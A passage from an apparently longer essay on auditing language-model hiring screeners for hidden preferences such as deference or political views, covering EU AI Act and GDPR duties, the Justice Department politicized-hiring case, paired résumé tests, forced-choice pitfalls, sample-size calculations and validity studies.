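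A vendor that only writes prompts for another company's language model knows even less about where the preferences came from. Article 10 applies only to test data when a developer does not train a model, and the vendor may argue that it falls into this category. The company that supplies the model must agree in writing with the vendor on the information and technical access it will provide. But the supplier may not know how its general training affected the way the model rates outspoken claims handlers.

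The vendor then assesses its own compliance, although it has a financial interest in finding nothing wrong. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, as the European Union confirmed in the Omnibus. Even an independent assessor, like New York's auditors, would miss the preference for deference if she only checked the vendor's list of risks against a standard that left it out.

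A national authority can demand the vendor's documents later. If the same corporate group developed both the language model and the screener, the EU's AI Office supervises the vendor instead and can order it to explain the system and provide access to it. The fine for breaching most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than New York's penalties. But an authority would have trouble proving a breach if the vendor had written a sensible risk assessment that did not mention deference.

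Monitoring after the sale gives the vendor another chance to notice a preference for traits such as deference or ideology. The vendor must collect and analyse data on how the product performs in use, some of which may come from employers. The Commission must issue guidance by 2 September 2027 with a template for the monitoring plan, though the Omnibus's preamble describes the template as voluntary. Vendors like templates because they save work, so a line suggesting checks on traits could influence them even without being binding. Without such a line, the vendor could monitor accuracy and sex ratios for years while the preference continued undetected.

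### What the employer has to do

The insurer, as the employer, has lighter duties than the vendor. Article 26 requires it to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the screener, monitor how the screener works and keep its logs for at least six months. The insurer must also tell candidates that it is using the screener, and inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

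These duties could help because the insurer, unlike the vendor, sees how the people it hired behave at work. A manager might notice that new claims handlers rarely question a decision. But she might be pleased to have a team that is easy to supervise, and the Act gives her no clear reason to report the pattern.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the screener so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for unexpected results, override it, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. But the overseer will usually see applications one at a time. An outspoken applicant with a score of 58 may have other weaknesses, so the rejection may look reasonable. To see a pattern, the overseer would have to sort hundreds of applications by tone, and the logs help only if they contain the applications or make it possible to find them.

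Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which describes who could be harmed and how. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The insurer would therefore have to assess software that prices life insurance, but not software that chooses its claims handlers.

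A ministry or a public employment agency would have to assess its hiring software. This could help if a screener favours one party's supporters, because the ministry could list people with other political views among those at risk. The ministry may refer to its data-protection assessment for matters already covered there. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data-protection risks. A data-protection assessment can cover whether the ministry stored applicants' political opinions securely without covering whether the screener penalised applicants for those opinions.

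Under Article 86, a rejected applicant who believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant who suspects political bias meets this condition more easily than one who suspects she was rejected for sounding too blunt. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably do little for job applicants before December 2027.

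Public bodies that enforce equality law have stronger powers. They can obtain from the market surveillance authority the documents that vendors and employers created under the Act. These will include no test report on political bias if nobody tested the screener for it. But when the documents do not settle whether someone has broken EU law protecting fundamental rights, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. This is probably the Act's most promising way to uncover political steering, though someone must suspect it first, and the body's mandate must cover political opinion.

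### Bans that stop at biometric data

Since February 2025 the Act has banned two practices that seem relevant to temperament and politics. The first is using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend this ban to job applicants. The second is using biometric data to sort individuals by characteristics such as race, religious belief or political opinion.

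Biometric data come from the technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as her face or voice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* describes the ban on emotion recognition as also concerning inferences from such data. An interview program therefore may not infer from an applicant's voice that she is angry, but it may give her a low score because a transcript of the interview shows that she contradicted the interviewer. Deference is not an emotion, so even a system that tried to detect it in her voice might fall outside the ban.

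The same distinction applies to politics. Many European CVs include a photograph, and a screener that analysed the applicant's face to guess her party would break the law. This ban would not cover a screener that inferred her party from her years at a party newspaper, because employment history is not biometric data.

Drawing the line there is defensible because the science of reading emotions from faces is disputed and people have little control over what their faces reveal. An applicant, by contrast, chooses what to put in her résumé, and the employer has to read it. If it mentions that she once stood for parliament, no rule can stop the reader from learning something about her politics. But the harm to her is the same whether the screener rejects her because of her face or her former employer.

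The ban on social scoring covers a wider range of traits, since it refers to "personal or personality characteristics". It applies to systems that evaluate people over a period of time and lead to treatment that is unjustified or occurs in a social context unrelated to the original data. The ban might cover a background-checking service that turned ten years of private posts into a "cooperativeness" score, but probably not a screener that reads one application for one job.

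### Using sensitive data to test for political bias

Comparing selection rates by political party requires data on applicants' politics, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes difficult to use. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, race, health and other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies.

In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could involve sensitive data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a vendor that inferred applicants' politics from their résumés to test its screener would probably need an exception too, even if it never asked about them. Consent may not qualify, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse.

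The European Union used the Omnibus to add a broader exception to the AI Act, Article 4a. The Act had already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to look for the biases that Article 10 covers. Article 4a extends this permission to employers that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The use must be strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a already applies, so a vendor can test its screener before its other duties begin.

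Article 4a permits employers to look for bias but expressly does not require them to. A provider of a hiring system will have its own duty under Article 10, but as the table shows, that duty does not mention politics.

Anyone relying on the exception must meet six conditions. They must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes. They must also control and document who has access to it, and not share it with other parties. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why they needed it. National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the exception strictly necessary and clearly limited.

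The caution is justified, because a list of job applicants sorted by political party would be dangerous if it leaked. But the conditions also limit audits. Keeping the data from outsiders makes it hard to involve an academic or an outside auditor. Deleting it means the vendor may be unable to repeat the test when it replaces the language model a year later. The exception also doesn't let anyone compel applicants to answer, and many would decline to tell a prospective employer how they vote.

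Tests with invented applicants avoid most of these difficulties because they reveal no real person's politics. Where such a test is good enough, the first condition rules out using real people's data.

Deference raises fewer legal problems because it is not one of the GDPR's special categories. The vendor would still need a lawful purpose and to tell applicants how it used their data. But the vendor could rate 10,000 old applications for deference, compare the scores and calculate a trait ratio without meeting any of the six conditions, provided the ratings did not also reveal something sensitive, such as a disability.

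## Audits that test for a named trait

An auditor who suspects that a screener favours a trait can group past applicants by that trait and compare selection rates. She can also run a paired test, submitting applications with equal qualifications that differ in one signal. Both methods are older than hiring algorithms, and the most thorough example of the first concerns a human committee.

### Sorting real applicants by their politics

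The US Justice Department hires new law graduates through its Honors Program and law students through a paid summer programme. These count as career posts, so department policy and civil service law forbid choosing people by political affiliation. Between 2002 and 2006, the department's divisions chose candidates to interview, and a small committee, usually dominated by political appointees, could then strike names without giving a reason. In April 2007, a group of employees complained anonymously to Congress that most of those struck off appeared to be Democrats or liberals. *An Investigation of Allegations of Politicized Hiring in the Department of Justice* (2008) describes a joint inquiry by the department's Office of the Inspector General and Office of Professional Responsibility.

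The investigators labelled each candidate liberal, conservative or neutral based on the work experience and activities in the application. Ties to the American Civil Liberties Union, Planned Parenthood or Earthjustice counted as liberal, and ties to the Federalist Society, the Christian Legal Society or the Family Research Council counted as conservative. Candidates with both kinds of tie, or with neither, counted as neutral. The investigators acknowledged that such labels can be "somewhat subjective" and listed the organisations in an appendix.

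These are the numbers of candidates the committee rejected in the two years with many rejections:

| Year and programme | Liberal | Conservative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 Honors | 80 of 100 (80%) | 4 of 46 (9%) | 223 of 765 (29%) |
| 2002 summer | 68 of 81 (84%) | 1 of 29 (3%) | 116 of 388 (30%) |
| 2006 Honors | 83 of 150 (55%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 98 of 424 (23%) |
| 2006 summer | 56 of 68 (82%) | 2 of 16 (13%) | 144 of 367 (39%) |

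In the 2002 Honors Program, the committee approved 20% of liberal candidates and 91% of conservative ones, which gives a trait ratio of 0.22. The ratios for the other three rows are 0.17, 0.54 and 0.20.

In the years between, the committee rejected far fewer Honors candidates: 1% in 2003, 2% in 2004 and 7% in 2005. The report gives no breakdown by affiliation for those years. Instead, the investigators looked at the rejected candidates' records and concluded that low grades, low class rank and less selective law schools could reasonably explain the decisions.

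Grades might also have explained the gaps in 2002 and 2006, so the investigators repeated the comparison among the strongest candidates. For the 2002 Honors Program, they used four criteria that officials had discussed when redesigning the process: attending a top-20 law school, ranking in the top fifth of the class, clerking for a federal judge and being on the law review. Seventy-one candidates met all four. The committee rejected 15 of the 18 liberals, 11 of the 48 neutral candidates and none of the five conservatives. If it had chosen 15 people to reject at random from the 23 liberals and conservatives, the chance of rejecting no conservatives would have been about 1 in 600.

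For 2006, the investigators adapted the standards that one committee member, career prosecutor Daniel Fridman, said he had used to approve candidates almost automatically. Among Honors candidates who met these standards, the committee rejected 40% of liberals, 6% of conservatives and 13% of neutral candidates. The figures for the summer programme were 81%, 17% and 33%. The comparison was hard to dismiss because it used the committee's own ideas of merit. However, the committee's chairman also blamed poor writing for rejections, and the investigators did not score writing.

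The result also depended on how political affiliation was measured. Among the 2006 summer candidates who had worked for a political party or politician, the committee rejected 66% of those with Democratic ties and 50% of those with Republican ties, a much smaller gap than the one by ideology. In the 2006 Honors Program, it rejected four of 19 members of the Federalist Society and two of seven members of its liberal counterpart, the American Constitution Society, a small difference. An auditor who checked only society membership in that programme could have cleared the committee. Among the 2006 summer candidates, however, the committee rejected one of the ten Federalist Society members and five of the six American Constitution Society members.

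### What documents and interviews added

The investigators had little evidence for 2002 besides the statistics. The committee had kept no record of its reasons, and its members denied considering politics. One e-mail called a candidate "probably quite liberal", but the sender said he had probably assumed the question concerned a political post. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the data indicated political selection, but it could not prove that any particular member had intentionally selected candidates for their politics.

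The evidence for 2006 was better, even though a staff assistant had destroyed the committee's marked-up applications before the investigation began, reportedly for lack of storage space. In a surviving e-mail, Esther Slater McDonald, a junior political appointee on the committee, objected to one candidate's "leftist commentary" and another's activity in the American Constitution Society. Fridman and the chairman, Michael Elston, both said she had written similar comments on other applications. When the investigators showed Elston about 50 strong applications that the committee had rejected, he often could not explain the rejections. He generally denied considering politics, but the investigators concluded that he and McDonald had broken civil service law and that Fridman had not.

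Elston also told the investigators that he had reacted badly to an essay in which an applicant hoped the work would stimulate her conscience as well as her brain. He wanted lawyers who would "follow the policies of the Department even if you disagree with them". That is partly a legitimate requirement for a government lawyer, but it is also close to selecting for deference. The investigators did not code applicants for deference, so their figures cannot show whether outspoken conservatives did worse than compliant ones.

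An auditor could test hiring software the same way. She would need the applications of everyone the screener rejected, a written rule for coding the trait and an independent measure of merit. Instead of the committee's e-mails, she would examine prompts, training records and messages between the employer and the vendor. She could also remove one affiliation from an application, have the screener judge it again, and repeat this test thousands of times. The Justice Department's investigators could not do this with the committee.

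### Paired tests on human employers

Researchers have long used paired tests to study discrimination by people. Gift and Gift (2014), in *Does Politics Influence Hiring*, sent 1,200 invented résumés to 400 job listings in two American counties, one strongly Republican and one strongly Democratic. Each employer received three résumés with similar skills and experience. One mentioned work on John McCain's presidential campaign, one mentioned work on Barack Obama's, and one listed a job at a trade organisation instead. Gift and Gift randomly assigned these political cues to the résumés, then counted interview invitations and other positive replies, known as callbacks:

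| County | Republican résumé | Non-partisan résumé | Democratic résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Republican | 19.7% | 17.1% | 14.1% |
| Mostly Democratic | 7.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |

Applicants from the local minority party received about three quarters as many callbacks as those from the majority party. This gap seems to come more from employers penalising opponents than from rewarding allies. Across both counties, belonging to the minority party reduced an applicant's chances of a callback compared with mentioning no party, while the evidence that belonging to the majority party increased them was mixed.

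The experiment also shows how pooling employers can hide a preference. Assuming each county received the same number of résumés, the overall callback rates were about 13.7% for Republicans and 12.1% for Democrats, a ratio of 0.88. An auditor who combined the counties would have seen a small gap favouring Republicans and missed that employers in the two counties had opposite preferences. The same could happen if an auditor pooled results from several employers' prompts.

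This is moderate evidence about employers in general. It comes from two fairly urban counties around the 2012 election, and all the applicants were male graduates with names that people generally perceive as white. Gift and Gift also used a one-tailed significance test, which is easier to pass than the usual kind. But Sinclair, Nilsson and Agerström found similar bias in *Judging Job Applicants by Their Politics*, a survey experiment with 973 employed people. Both Democrats and Republicans discriminated against applicants from the other side. The effect was small on ratings of competence, moderate on hiring judgements and large on ratings of warmth. This suggests that people rejected political opponents more because they did not want to work with them than because they thought them incapable.

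Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2018) also point out that a callback rate reveals an employer's preference only among candidates near the quality at which it decides to call people. A preference could be strong among average candidates and absent among excellent ones, or the reverse. They asked employers to rate résumés the employers knew were hypothetical, and used the ratings to match them with real job seekers, which gave the employers a reason to answer honestly. If screening software produces scores, an auditor can get similar detail by testing weak, average and strong applications.

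### Designing a deference test for a language model

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues show how to run a paired test on a language model. They took real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application that differed only in signs of the applicant's race and sex, and asked language models to rate them from 1 to 5. In a separate check, the models recognised the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time in most cases. The models, which are now old, rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated minority candidates higher than white ones.

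The same procedure could test for deference or political outlook. For politics, an auditor could copy Gift and Gift and vary the party the applicant had volunteered for. This would isolate the signal better than the early language-model tests of political affiliation did. Deference is harder to test for because no club or job title indicates it as clearly.

Suppose the auditor wants to test the insurer's screener for claims handlers. She first defines deference, for example as keeping quiet when one disagrees with a superior. Following lawful instructions does not count, because the job requires that of everyone. She then collects 300 applications of varying strength, with many close to the screener's cut-off, and prepares a deferential and an outspoken version of each. She could use any of these signals:

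| Signal | Deferential version | Outspoken version | What else it might convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club | Sings in a choir | Belongs to a debating society | Skill in argument, social background |
| Tone of cover letter | "I would be glad to learn your methods" | "I would be glad to challenge your methods" | Confidence, experience, bad manners |
| Disagreement with a manager | Doubted a new claims form, said nothing and used it | Doubted a new claims form, told the manager and used it | Initiative, judgement, being hard to manage |

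The debating society is the weakest signal, because a claims handler who argues well may be better at the job. Tone is better but still ambiguous. The account of a disagreement comes closest to the definition, provided that both versions end the same way. In each, the manager keeps the form, the applicant uses it, and nobody learns who was right. If the outspoken applicant turned out to be right, the story would also show good judgement.

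Even a well-written pair of passages may differ in more than deference. Before the test, the auditor should have people who do not know its purpose rate the passages for deference, competence, friendliness and quality of writing, and keep only the pairs that differ clearly in deference and hardly at all in the rest. She should also have the language model behind the screener rate them, since its ratings may differ from people's. If the model rates both passages in a pair as equally deferential, a result of "no preference" is very weak evidence that the screener does not select for deference.

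She needs several independently written passages for each version. As we saw earlier, rewording a résumé can reverse a language model's choice between two equally competent candidates, so a result from a single pair of sentences might be due to the wording and not the trait. To measure the effect of wording alone, she adds pairs of passages that are equally deferential but worded differently. She also prepares versions in which the applicant has two years less experience. If silence about the claims form raises the score as much as two more years of experience, the employer will understand how large the preference is.

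The auditor then runs every application through the screener with the same prompt, model version, settings and cut-off that the insurer uses. She should also repeat the test with reworded prompts. Gaebler and colleagues tried several prompt variants on one model, including an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and found the same general pattern each time.

Suppose she has 1,000 pairs. The screener advances both versions in 130 of them, only the deferential version in 70, only the outspoken version in 20, and neither in 780. The selection rates are 20% for the deferential версions and 15% for the outspoken ones, a trait ratio of 0.75. The 910 pairs with matching decisions don't show which version the screener favors. If it favored neither, the other 90 would split roughly 45 to 45, and a split as uneven as 70 to 20 would almost never happen by chance.

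This would be good evidence that the screener favors the deferential account. Calling it steering also requires judging that a claims handler doesn't need to keep quiet, which the insurer could dispute with evidence from the job.

A negative result would be weaker evidence. Gaebler and colleagues warn that changing names alone is usually a conservative test, because a screener that ignores names may respond to other clues about race or sex. A deferential applicant may also write differently throughout her application and describe every job more modestly, so changing one paragraph could easily understate how differently the screener treats her.

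### How forced choices can create a false preference

Some audits show a language model two applications and ask which candidate is better. This method can fail badly if the model has to pick one. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open language models on 620 invented Australian résumés made from 20 originals. The last section of each résumé signalled an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or gave no such signal. When the models had to choose, they selected the other groups at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo comparison, which would look like severe adverse impact in a real selection process.

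The disparity disappeared when Chen and Xiao let the models declare a tie, which seven of the nine did in at least 94% of pairs. When the models scored each résumé alone, any common difference between the minority groups and the Anglo résumés was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

When a model must pick one of two almost identical candidates, any small difference can decide the choice. It might choose one type of résumé 72% of the time and the other 28%, a ratio of 0.39, even though it would have scored them within a fraction of a point of each other. In the experiment, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. They also tended to pick fuller résumés. In comparisons with a version that lacked the last section, they chose résumés with a neutral last section slightly more often than those with any of the ethnic signals, so having something in that section seemed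 to matter more than which group it suggested.

Showing every pair in both orders is the simplest remedy. A model that always picks the first candidate will then pick each version half the time. Letting the model call a tie separates real preferences from arbitrary ones. Auditors can also include pairs of identical applications, a check that Chen and Xiao do not report. If the model picks the first copy 80% of the time, the auditor knows how strong its positional bias is. If it calls identical applications a tie but often picks a winner when applications differ in deference, the preference is more credible.

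Allowing ties can conceal a preference, because a model may declare a tie to avoid a difficult decision. A tie-breaking preference will affect real people if the insurer makes the screener choose between near-equals, for example to fill the last place on a shortlist. The audit should therefore use the same format as the employer. A forced choice is relevant evidence if the screener ranks applicants in pairs, but misleading if it scores them one at a time.

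Asking for a yes-or-no decision can also hide a preference. When Chen and Xiao asked for one on each résumé, most of the models advanced everyone, which left no difference to measure. The invented candidates met all the mandatory criteria, so they may have been too good. This is another reason to include applications near the cut-off.

### How many applications a test needs

Small preferences take large samples to detect. Suppose a screener selects 20% of deferential applicants and 15% of outspoken ones. An auditor who compares two separate groups, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 900 applications in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Statisticians call that chance the test's power. The usual approximation is:

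*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.20 − 0.15)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the two groups' results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of applications needed. A five-point gap is worth finding because a preference of that size can compound over several stages of hiring.

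Paired tests need fewer applications because both versions share the same qualifications. If the screener favours only the deferential version in 7% of pairs and only the outspoken one in 2%, as in the deference example, about 280 pairs would be enough, or 560 applications instead of 1,800. The reduction depends on how often the two versions get the same decision, so testing an erratic screener takes more pairs.

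An auditor who tests many traits will also get false alarms. If she tests 50 traits that the screener ignores, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she should expect two or three to look significant. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 92% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so she tests each trait at 0.1% instead of 5%. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.29, and she needs about 1,960 applications per group, slightly more than twice as many as before.

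Testing 50 traits separately would then take 196,000 applications. The auditor could reduce this number by varying several traits at once, as in a conjoint experiment, where each candidate has a random combination of characteristics. Pan and Zhang (2022) combined such an experiment on hiring managers with a large résumé audit in *Does ideology influence hiring in China*. If each invented application carried five randomly chosen signals, the auditor could test 50 traits in ten batches of 3,920, or 39,200 applications. She would have to assume that the signals do not strongly affect one another and that a résumé with five of them still looks normal.

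A language model can screen this many applications easily. Most of the work is probably in writing and checking the applications and getting access to the screener. An auditor without access would have to apply for advertised jobs, as Gift and Gift did, and her fake applications would waste employers' time. A study of real applicants is more limited, because a firm that receives 200 applications a year will never have enough to detect a five-point gap.

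### What happens when the coding is wrong

An audit of real applicants requires someone to judge who has the trait, and mistakes usually make the screener's preference look weaker than it is. Suppose that half the applicants are deferential, and that the screener selects 32% of them and 8% of the others. If the person judging deference classifies 80% of each group correctly, and the errors are unrelated to selection, the measured rates will be about 27% and 13%.

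Of the people the coder labels deferential, 80% really are, so the selection rate for this group is 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 8%, or 27.2%. The rate for people labeled not deferential is 0.2 × 32% + 0.8 × 8%, or 12.8%. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 14.4, and the trait ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.47.

A preference this strong would still be obvious, but a weaker one might not be. True rates of 20% and 15% would appear as 19% and 16%, and the auditor would need about 2,500 applications per group instead of 900. Selection for rare traits is even harder to detect. If only 10% of applicants are deferential and the coder is still right 80% of the time, most applicants labeled deferential are not, and true rates of 32% and 8% would appear as 15.4% and 8.6%.

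The auditor can correct for coding errors if she knows how accurate the coding is. When half the pool has the trait and accuracy is 80%, the observed gap is 60% of the true one, so she divides by 0.6. She could estimate the accuracy by having several trained people code a sample carefully, though they may not agree on what deference looks like.

This correction assumes that the coder's mistakes are unrelated to the screener's decisions. Suppose the coder mistakes clumsy writing for bluntness, and the screener marks down clumsy writing because the job involves letters to customers. The results would then show a bias against outspoken people that does not exist. This error is especially likely if the auditor codes the applications with the same language model that the insurer uses to screen them.

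The Justice Department's investigators coded only what the applications contained, while McDonald had searched the internet for candidates' views. The investigators may therefore have classified some candidates she considered liberal as neutral, which would make the true gap larger than the published one.

### Objections to testing for traits

The most serious objection is that recording applicants' politics could help employers discriminate. The Justice Department committee had to read applications and search the web to find liberals, and a record of each applicant's party would have spared it that work.

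Invented applicants avoid most of this problem, so auditors should normally use them to test a language model, and code real applicants only when there is already reason to suspect the employer. But invented applicants can only show how a screener responds to the signals the auditor included. They cannot show how many real people lost a chance at a job, or whether the preference comes from a clue the auditor left out.

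Where an investigator does need real applicants, the employer could give its applications and decisions to a university or a statistical agency, which would code the trait and return only the selection rates, so the employer would never see anyone's label. The outside body would still hold a sensitive database that someone could steal or demand in a lawsuit, and the EU's exception for bias testing does not allow this sharing. Selection rates can also expose people in small groups. The 2006 summer programme had only 16 conservative candidates, two of whom were rejected, and a colleague who knew the applicants could probably work out who they were.

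Critics can also object that nobody agrees on how to measure these traits. The Justice Department case supports this objection, since the gap in the 2006 summer programme was 69 points when measured by ideology and 16 when measured by party. Deference is even harder to measure, because a person may write politely and argue fiercely at work, or the reverse. An auditor can publish her definitions and report the results of every measure she tried, including null results. Readers could then see whether the finding depends on one questionable choice, though they still would not know which measure was right.

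The choice of traits is also political. A city council controlled by one party might order tests only for bias against its own supporters. Employers' groups might want deference left off the list of traits, and trade unions might want it at the top. Someone has to decide what goes on the list, but a regulator could reduce suspicion about the choice by publishing the list before any testing and inviting comments. It could also require tests for bias in both directions, with a neutral version like the one Gift and Gift used.

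Publishing the list of traits would also let vendors adjust their products to pass. If a regulator announced that it would test for party membership and responses to a disagreement with a manager, a vendor could train its screener to ignore those signals without removing related preferences. The regulator could make cheating harder by keeping the exact wording of the test applications secret and changing it every year, but this would not help detect a trait that nobody had thought to list.

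## Audits that look for preferences nobody has named

An auditor can't test for every trait by name, because people differ in more ways than she can list. A screener might mark down people who have changed careers, write long sentences or mention their children. It might also respond to combinations of traits, and a list of 50 traits contains 1,225 pairs. An auditor who finds no preference for deference or for a political party has learned very little about other traits or combinations.

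An auditor can also test whether irrelevant details change the screener's decisions, search its past decisions for patterns, examine the model inside it, or track the make-up of new hires over several years. None of these methods requires a complete list of traits, but someone still has to judge whether any preference they reveal is relevant to the job.

### Testing validity with invented candidates

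An auditor can ask whether a screener picks the better candidate, regardless of group. Real applications are of limited use for this because nobody knows which of two applicants would have done the job better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by inventing candidates whose relative merit they knew.

Researchers collected 186 job descriptions, used a language model to list the required and preferred qualifications for each, and generated a résumé that met the requirements exactly. They created worse candidates by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and better candidates by adding preferred ones. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by copying a résumé, rewording it and adding different signs of race and sex to each copy. The language models they tested could choose either candidate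 or declare a tie.

Pairs with a better candidate test criterion validity, which requires relevant qualifications to affect the decision. Equal pairs test discriminant validity, which requires irrelevant characteristics to leave it unchanged. The formulas are simple:

Criterion validity = (pairs in which the screener chose the better candidate) / (all pairs with a better candidate)

Discriminant validity = (pairs in which the screener declared a tie) / (all equally qualified pairs)

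These are the results for two occupations:

| Model | Criterion validity, software engineers | Criterion validity, nurse practitioners | Discriminant validity, software engineers | Discriminant validity, nurse practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
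| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Gemma 3 12B nearly always chose the better software engineer, but it declared a tie in only 37% of equal pairs, so it usually picked a winner between equally qualified candidates. Llama 3.3 70B declared ties too readily. This made it accurate on equal pairs, but ties also accounted for 94% of its mistakes on unequal pairs. A screener that always declared a tie would have perfect discriminant validity but be useless, so an auditor needs to measure both how often a screener picks the better candidate and how often it declares a tie between equal ones.

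Small differences in merit were harder to recognise. GPT-5 chose the better candidate in 98% to 99% of pairs that differed by three qualifications, but in only 83% to 90% of pairs that differed by one. Newer models may do better. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. When Castleman and colleagues reworded it by hand, Gemma's discriminant validity for software engineers rose from 0.37 to 0.89, but its criterion validity fell from 0.96 to 0.69. An employer therefore has to test the prompt it uses.

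### Replacing race and sex with other irrelevant details

The same method can reveal other preferences if the auditor replaces the signs of race and sex with other details. For the insurer's screener, she could collect 200 details from real applications that experienced claims handlers consider irrelevant, such as a hobby, a job at a party newspaper or an account of a disagreement with a manager. She could then make 5,000 pairs of equally qualified candidates and give each candidate one detail at random, so that each detail appears about 50 times. She would also make pairs that differ only in wording. If 95% of the reworded pairs tie but only 85% of the pairs with added details do, the details are affecting the screener's choices, even if she doesn't yet know which ones.

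The auditor must then check the direction of those choices, because discriminant validity measures only how often the screener picks a winner. Suppose the screener picks a winner in 20 of the 50 pairs that include the party newspaper. If the candidate with the newspaper wins ten and loses ten, the screener is probably unstable. If that candidate wins one and loses 19, the auditor has reason to suspect a preference. With 200 details, a few lopsided results will occur by chance, so the auditor should confirm this one with a paired test on new applications.

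The test covers only the details she collected, though testing 200 details this way takes little more work than testing a handful. A more serious weakness is that someone must decide what is relevant. Castleman and colleagues took the relevant qualifications from the job descriptions, which often list qualities such as "passion" or "curiosity". If the insurer advertised for someone "cooperative", a test based on the advertisement might count deference as a qualification and give the screener credit for selecting it.

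### An earlier audit of two personality tools

A simpler check is whether a tool gives the same person the same score twice. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, ran this check on Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predicted personality from a résumé or a social media profile. Using the applications of 94 graduate students in technical fields, they compared scores from different versions of the same person's material. A common standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals is a correlation of at least 0.90 between repeated measurements, and preferably 0.95.

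Crystal's dominance scores for PDF résumés had a correlation of only 0.82 with its scores for the same résumés in plain text. Using a PDF instead of plain text doubled two people's "steadiness" scores from about 30 to about 60 and roughly halved the scores of two others. Humantic AI handled file formats well, but its extraversion scores for résumés with and without a LinkedIn URL had a correlation of just 0.08. Those two sets of scores were about four months apart, which may explain a little of the change, although identical résumés scored a month apart gave correlations above 0.96.

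Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool was a valid basis for high-stakes decisions. A score that depends on the file format is a poor measure of personality. The subscriptions cost about $3,000, and the researchers needed no help from either company. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but the researchers turned down the offer so that they could stay independent.

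Both products may have changed since 2021. A stability test can give grounds for rejecting a tool, but it can't show that the tool is free of steering, because a screener that gave every deferential applicant 20 extra points would be perfectly stable.

### Why job-performance data can mislead

Checking whether high-scoring hires do well at the job gives an employer only limited evidence, because the employer never observes how the people it rejected would have done.

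In the earlier example, the insurer's screener selected 160 deferential people and 40 others from 1,000 applicants. If the insurer hired all 200, it doesn't know how the 460 non-deferential people it turned away would have performed. If the screener marked non-deferential applicants down for their manner, the 40 who were hired needed better qualifications to get through, so they may outperform their deferential colleagues. A manager who didn't know they had faced a higher bar might take their success as proof that the screener treats outspoken people well.

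Performance ratings can also reflect the preference the auditor is looking for, since supervisors may rate deferential people more highly for the same work. Measures that do not depend on the supervisor's opinion are better. The insurer could have someone who does not know the handlers recheck a sample of their claims, or count how many of their decisions customers successfully appeal. But a handler who approves every claim will have no appeals, so the insurer needs more than one measure.

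### Admitting some applicants at random

The only direct way to learn about rejected applicants is to hire some of them. Suppose the insurer hires a random 5% of the 800 people its screener rejected. Of these 40 people, about 17 would be deferential and 23 would not. The insurer hides the screener's scores from the new hires' managers and compares the new hires' work with that of the 200 people the screener chose. If the two groups do equally well, the insurer has learned, without naming any trait, that the screener is not measuring what the job requires.

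The test would not show whether the screener favoured deference, favoured something else or chose almost at random. It is also fairly insensitive. If individual performance scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a comparison of 40 people with 200 will often miss a difference smaller than about five points. A screener that ranks people mainly by ability but adds a small bonus for deference can still pass, because the people it chooses will do better on average than the people it rejects.

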